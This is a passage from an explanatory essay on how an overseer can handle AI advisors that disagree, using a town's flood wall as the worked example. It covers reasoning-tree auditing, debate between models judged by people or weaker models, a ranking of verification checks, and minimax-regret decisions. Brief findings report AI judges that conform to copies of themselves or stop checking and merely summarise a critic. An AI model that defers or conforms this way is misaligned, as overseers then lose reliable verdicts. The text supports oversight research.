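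CARE also depends on quality being the strongest influence the judges share. If answer length affected them more, CARE would give the most weight to the judges that cared most about length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this with a small set of human-rated answers. Such a check would matter even more to the town, because no method that uses only the advisors' answers could detect a fault that lowered every recommendation by one metre.

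## Examining reasons and acting without a combined answer

A fault that affects every advisor's answer, such as a shared outdated sea-level figure, may be easy to see in their reasoning. An overseer can therefore ask the advisors how they reached their answers and check whatever can be checked. If the advisors still disagree, the overseer can sometimes choose an action without deciding which of them is right.

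### Right answers for wrong reasons

Katzenberger and colleagues describe two ways climate scientists evaluate models. In performance-oriented evaluation, they look for the models whose output is closest to observations, and in process-oriented evaluation, for those that best capture the mechanisms involved. For a process-oriented evaluation of rainfall models, researchers would also check whether each model gets the winds right.

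A model whose errors cancel, like the tuned models described earlier, can pass the performance test but fail the process test. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a 2022 study of CMIP6 models in which errors in cloud cover partly offset errors in the amount of liquid water in the clouds. The models' figures for the clouds' effect on radiation therefore looked better than their simulation of the clouds. Other researchers developed a measure for hot temperature extremes called the additive error. It splits the temperature into four components, such as the long-term average and the daily range, and adds up the sizes of the errors in each, so that errors in different components can't cancel.

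The town could do the same with a past storm for which it has separate measurements.

| Component | Measured | Advisor D | Advisor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Storm surge | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 0.9 m |
| Waves | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Total | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Error of the total | | 0 | 0.2 m |
| Sum of the separate errors | | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |

D's total is exactly right only because D overestimates the surge by as much as it underestimates the waves. If waves later doubled in height, the right total would be 3.2 metres. D's method would give 2.7 metres and E's would give 3.5, so E would be closer.

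Process checks take more work, and researchers have to know which processes matter. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a method for finding present-day processes that explain why models' projections differ, then using observations of those processes to adjust the projection. In a simulated test on Antarctic ozone, the method did better than a plain average of the models. When researchers applied it to the winds around Antarctica, it reduced the uncertainty but barely changed the average projection.

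A language model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, so the engineers learn less about the advisor from them than climate scientists learn about a model from a process check. The engineers can still judge the reasons as an argument. If the figures are right and the height follows from them, the recommendation is justified even if the advisor made up the explanation afterwards.

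### Finding the step where the reasoning parts

Two long reports with different conclusions may agree on most points. The engineers can compare them step by step and check where they differ, rather than judge each report as a whole. In an earlier example, A and E differed in their allowance for sea-level rise, which explained half of their disagreement.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, automated this kind of comparison. Their system, AgentAuditor, uses the written reasoning of several AI agents that have attempted the same problem:

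1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that have similar meanings, which produces a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the better-supported branch after checking the facts, logic and assumptions.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and continues until it reaches an answer.

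In one problem about pizza, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes and another that counted an extra person. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on problems with known answers, chosen so that it could not succeed by following the more popular branch.

The experiments covered four ways of organising the agents and four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On average, the system was right 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote, with gains between 1.0 and 5.7 points. A language model that judged the agents' complete reasoning did slightly worse than the vote in three of the four set-ups.

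The difference was largest when most of the agents were wrong but at least one was right. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer on a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Majority right | Majority wrong, a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging the complete reasoning | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
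| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor chose a wrong answer in 2.7% of the cases in which the majority was right. At these rates, it is more accurate than a majority vote only if the minority is right on more than one question for every 24 on which the majority is right. On harder competition problems, it chose the right answer in 81.8% of the cases in which only a minority had it, but judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 11 such cases.

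All the agents in these tests were small models, and the gains were smaller with stronger models. On the school problems, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. Yang and colleagues point out that the method can't help when all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning. If all the town's advisors used the same outdated sea-level figure, the tree would not fork at that step, and the auditor would not examine it. The engineers should therefore also check the most important steps on which the advisors agree.

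### Advisors that argue before a judge

An overseer who can't find the crucial step alone could ask the advisors to look for it in one another's work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten topics in science and technology that few people know well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three short turns each. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI consultant that argued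 for either the true statement or the false one.

| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy, but only to 57.6%. That seems to correspond to 53 of 92 judges, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Those who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

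Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma declined by statistically significant amounts, but Claude's decline could be chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. Letting the judges confer did not reliably help, since panels made up of copies of one model tended to conform to the majority view. An overseer should therefore be wary of letting a third, weaker AI system judge a debate between two advisors.

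In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for when a weak AI judge does benefit from debate. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Unlike Carro's debaters, neither had to defend an assigned position. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers used a score that weighted recognising right and wrong solutions equally, and compared the debates with sessions in which the proposer argued alone.

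The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The score rose mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In one of the pairings that didn't improve, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the verdicts the researchers reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Otherwise, it tended to summarise the critic's claims.

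Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose answers a computer could verify. But their result suggests that the town's engineers could ask D and E to criticise each other's working once, then check the specific objections themselves. If D objects that E has counted the sinking of the land twice, the engineers can check this without knowing which wall height is right.

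### Why an outside check can outweigh more opinions

Checking an objection against a calculation or a measurement adds evidence that does not depend on what the advisors learned in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, ranks eight kinds of check from strongest to weakest. The right-hand column gives possible counterparts for the flood wall.

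| Kind of check | Flood-wall counterpart |
|---|---|
| Formal proof that a computer verifies | Proof that the design program applies its formula correctly |
| Test that a computer runs | Running the wave calculation on past storms |
| Physical measurement | Surveying the tide gauge |
| Support from a cited source | Looking up the sea-level report that E cites |
| Score from a trained checking model | Having such a model grade each advisor's working |
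| Human expert judgement | Asking a coastal engineer |
| Agreement among AI agents | Counting the advisors on each side |
| An AI model's own opinion | Asking E whether it is sure |

A computer test ranks high because it examines the particular result and runs independently of the model that produced it. A model's confidence at best reflects how often similar answers were right, and it can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar case without warning. Ding and colleagues mention a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own.

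One good check can outweigh the unanimous agreement of the advisors. In the earlier example, where each advisor is right 70% of the time and there is a 40% chance that all of them copied one source, the likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement never exceeds 3.6, however many advisors there are. If a survey of the tide gauge is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the advisors' sources, its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If the engineers start at even odds, all five advisors say that the gauge is stable, and the survey finds that it is sinking, the probability that it is sinking is 86%.

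The survey settles only the question about the gauge. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can lend undeserved credibility to the claims presented with it. For example, a computer can verify a proof completely, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Similarly, a correct calculation of wave height does not show that the advisor chose the right storm to design for. A genuine source may also fail to support the conclusion an advisor draws from it.

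The ranking is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and an overseer might reasonably trust an experienced engineer more than a trained checking model. The survey also found that people often can't make the stronger checks. Of the 24 research systems it examined in detail, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. The town could avoid this problem by requiring advisors to supply their data and calculations with every recommendation.

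Some claims can't be checked against an outside result. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that predicts the result of a clinical trial before anyone has run it. A reader can check the sources and the logic, but the result doesn't exist yet. The town can't yet check predictions about the storms of the next fifty years either. After the engineers have corrected every error they can find, D and E may still disagree about how fast the sea will rise.

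### The case for keeping a set of credible models

The overseer would usually give each remaining answer a probability next, but may have no good reason to choose any particular weights. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that decision-makers should then keep all the credible models and choose an action that does reasonably well under each. No agreed test shows which climate model is best, and Manski describes climate models as *partially identified*, meaning that the data and well-supported assumptions rule out some possibilities but leave more than one.

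Manski objects to what he calls "incredible certitude", in which researchers adopt assumptions they can't defend in order to reach a precise answer. Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions but make those conclusions less believable. He doesn't think preferring the simplest theory solves the problem, because he sees no serious reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true.

Keeping a set also separates the researchers' job, deciding which possibilities are credible, from society's job, deciding how bad each outcome would be. In the town, the engineers would set the range of possible wall heights, and the council would decide how much worse a flood is than an unnecessary metre of concrete. Manski accepts that the council could then call its choice reasonable but not optimal.

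Combining overlapping evidence can narrow the set of possible values. Manski gives an example in which records from three doctors put the chance that a patient survives at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, has no effect on this result. An overseer could combine AI advisors' ranges in this way, but only with good reason to think that every range contains the truth. The overconfident ranges in Lorenz and Fritz's panels would not meet that condition.

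Dethier, in *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, objects that a set discards useful information, because the distribution of the models' results is evidence about how uncertain people should be. Suppose 19 of 20 independent advisors recommend 2.2 metres and one recommends 4.5, and another panel has the two recommendations swapped. Both panels give the same range, but most people would draw very different conclusions from them.

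The loss can matter when a result is used in a further calculation. Climate scientists use simulated patterns of warming to estimate how much past warming greenhouse gases caused. Dethier reports that, in tests on data with known properties, methods that used the variation between models were more accurate and reliable than methods that used one model or the average. He compares using only the average to rounding a figure halfway through a sum. These tests support using the variation, but they did not compare a probability distribution with a set.

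Dethier also argues that sets are worse at representing extremes. Even if ten models were a random sample of the possibilities, there would be only a 40% chance that any of them represented an extreme with a 5% probability. Real ensembles probably do worse, because modellers avoid unusual results. A set stops at the models' highest answer, while a statistical method can extend the distribution beyond the models' answers.

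How much this helps the town depends on its advisors. If the engineers fit a bell curve to all five recommendations, they get a 5% chance that the need exceeds 4.5 metres. If they weight each base model equally instead, the corresponding height is 5.1 metres. Three base models are too few to show the shape of the curve, so the town would lose little reliable information by using a set. Dethier's objection would be much stronger if the town had twenty independently developed advisors and a long record of their errors.

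### Minimax regret and the flood wall

A set of possibilities does not by itself give a wall height, so the engineers also need a rule for choosing one. One such rule, *minimax regret*, picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest, where *regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the situation that occurs.

Suppose each metre of wall costs 1 unit to build, and each metre the wall is too low by causes 5 units of flood damage. Building one metre too high wastes 1 unit, while building one metre too low causes 5 units of damage but saves 1 unit of construction, so its regret is 4.

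The engineers count A, B and C as one advisor, using their median of 2.2 metres, and accept that the true need lies somewhere between 2.2 and 4.5. For a wall of height h, the largest regret from building too high is h − 2.2, and the largest from building too low is 4 × (4.5 − h). Raising the wall increases one and reduces the other, so the best height is where they are equal:

h = (4 × 4.5 + 2.2) / 5 = 4.04 metres.

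| Wall | Regret if need is 2.2 m | If 3.0 m | If 4.5 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 m | 0 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3.0 m | 0.8 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4.04 m | 1.84 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 4.5 m | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.3 |

The answer is 4.04 metres regardless of the advisors' weights or how many copies of A there are, because the formula uses only the costs and the ends of the range.

The weights would have mattered a great deal if the engineers had tried to minimise expected cost. If 2.2, 3.0 and 4.5 metres are the only possible needs, the wall with the lowest expected cost is 3.0 metres high when E has slightly less than 20% of the weight and 4.5 metres high when E has slightly more. E's weight was 20.7% in the earlier calculation based on performance and independence, and 11.1% in the one based on performance alone. A smoother distribution of possible needs would make the jump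 less abrupt, but the engineers would still need to justify a fairly precise weight for E.

Minimax regret is less cautious than the *maximin* rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Whatever the town builds, its total cost is highest if it needs 4.5 metres, so under maximin it would build the full 4.5, regardless of the money this would waste if the need were only 2.2.

Minimax regret still requires an estimate of how bad each error would be. If building too low were only as bad as building too high, the minimax regret wall would be 3.35 metres. If it were nine times as bad, the wall would be 4.27 metres. The relationship between damage and the amount of overtopping also matters. If any overtopping, however slight, led to the same regret of 3 units, the right choice would be 4.5 metres, because every lower wall could produce that regret, while a 4.5-metre wall could produce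 a regret of at most 2.3 from being too high.

### The climate-policy application

In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to greenhouse gas emissions. As Manski explains, cutting emissions quickly costs more now, while cutting them slowly allows more damage later. They used an economic model to put the cost of cutting emissions and the damage on one scale. They assumed that the economic model was right and that one of six prominent climate models was right, without assuming which.

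They worked out the best path of emission cuts for each of the six climate models, assuming that model was correct. They then calculated how much welfare would be lost by following each path if one of the other models were correct instead. The rule selected the path with the smallest worst-case loss.

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) also accounted for uncertainty about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. It combined the six climate models with different discount rates to get 42 possible situations, then compared 43 policies across them. The analysis favoured a relatively low discount rate, which gives more weight to damage in the distant future.

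The 2021 study shows that a planner can use several climate models without averaging them, but its planner chose only among policies that were each best under one model. If the town were limited in the same way to 2.2, 3.0 or 4.5 metres, it would pick 4.5 and miss the better compromise of 4.04. The results also depend on one of the six models being right. If all six share an error, the true regret could be larger than any the study calculated.

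### Which advisors to admit

Removing the weights makes the choice of advisors more important. The next table keeps the original costs and changes only the advice the town accepts.

| Advice admitted | Range | Wall | Largest regret within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three base models | 2.2–4.5 m | 4.04 m | 1.84 |
| Without D | 2.2–4.5 m | 4.04 m | 1.84 |
| Without E | 2.2–3.0 m | 2.84 m | 0.64 |
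| Without A, B and C | 3.0–4.5 m | 4.20 m | 1.20 |
| With a new advisor at 6.0 m | 2.2–6.0 m | 5.24 m | 3.04 |

Leaving out E can make the decision look safer than it is. The largest regret falls to 0.64, but the regret from a wall of 2.84 metres would be 6.64 if E was right. D has no effect on the result, however good its record, because its answer is in the middle.

An absurd answer distorts minimax regret more than it does an average. If E had recommended 45 metres, the plain average of the five recommendations would be 10.9 metres, while minimax regret would give 36.4 metres, so the engineers would have to screen out such an answer first.

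Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, explain that some good actions look pointless if the set is too small. Without E, for example, every wall above 3.0 metres seems a waste of money. They add that if the set is too large, the decision-maker keeps considering actions that a realistic set would rule out.

They propose letting a possibility belong to the set partly, with a degree between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one, so the engineers can lower E's without raising anyone else's. In one version of the method, the engineers multiply the regret in each situation by its degree. If 2.2 and 3.0 metres have a degree of 1, the choice of wall depends on the degree for 4.5 metres as follows:

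- 1 gives a wall of 4.04 metres;
- 0.5 gives 3.73 metres;
- 0.25 gives 3.35 metres;
- anything below about 0.1 gives 2.84 metres, as if E had been left out.

This avoids a sudden choice between admitting E and excluding it. But the engineers would have to defend the degree, which may be as hard as defending a weight. Dominitz and Manski leave to future research whether decision-makers would find the idea useful.

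They also consider the possibility that the truth is "none of the above". Calculating regret requires a description of the situation, so for this case they suggest setting limits on how good or bad the results could be. The town might assume that all its advisors' estimates could be too low, but by no more than half a metre. The top of the range would then be 5.0 metres and the wall would be 4.44 metres. Unlike a weighted average, this method can give a wall higher than any advisor recommended if the margin is large enough.

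### Looking for better options

An overseer can sometimes reduce the largest regret by adding to the list of actions. If a decision covers many cases, it may be possible to divide them. Suppose a hospital board's AI advisors put the success rate of treatment A between 40% and 60%, and that of treatment B between 30% and 80%. Giving everyone A could lose up to 40 percentage points compared with B, and giving everyone B could lose up to 30 compared with A. Manski shows that a planner who can divide the patients should give B to a share equal to

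40 / (40 + 30) = 57%.

The largest possible loss then falls to 17 points. If the board recorded the results, it would also learn which treatment works better.

The town could build the wall in stages, starting with 3.0 metres on foundations that could support 4.5. The stronger foundations would cost an extra 0.5 units, and raising the wall later would cost 0.5 units more than building to the full height at once. The regret would be 1.3 if the need turned out to be 2.2 metres, 0.5 if it was 3.0, and 1.0 if it was 4.5. The largest of these is well below the 1.84 for a single wall of 4.04 metres. The plan works only if the town finds out in time that it needs a higher wall and then raises it. If the storm came first, the regret could reach 6.5, so the council would need to decide in advance what sea level would trigger the work and set aside the money for it.
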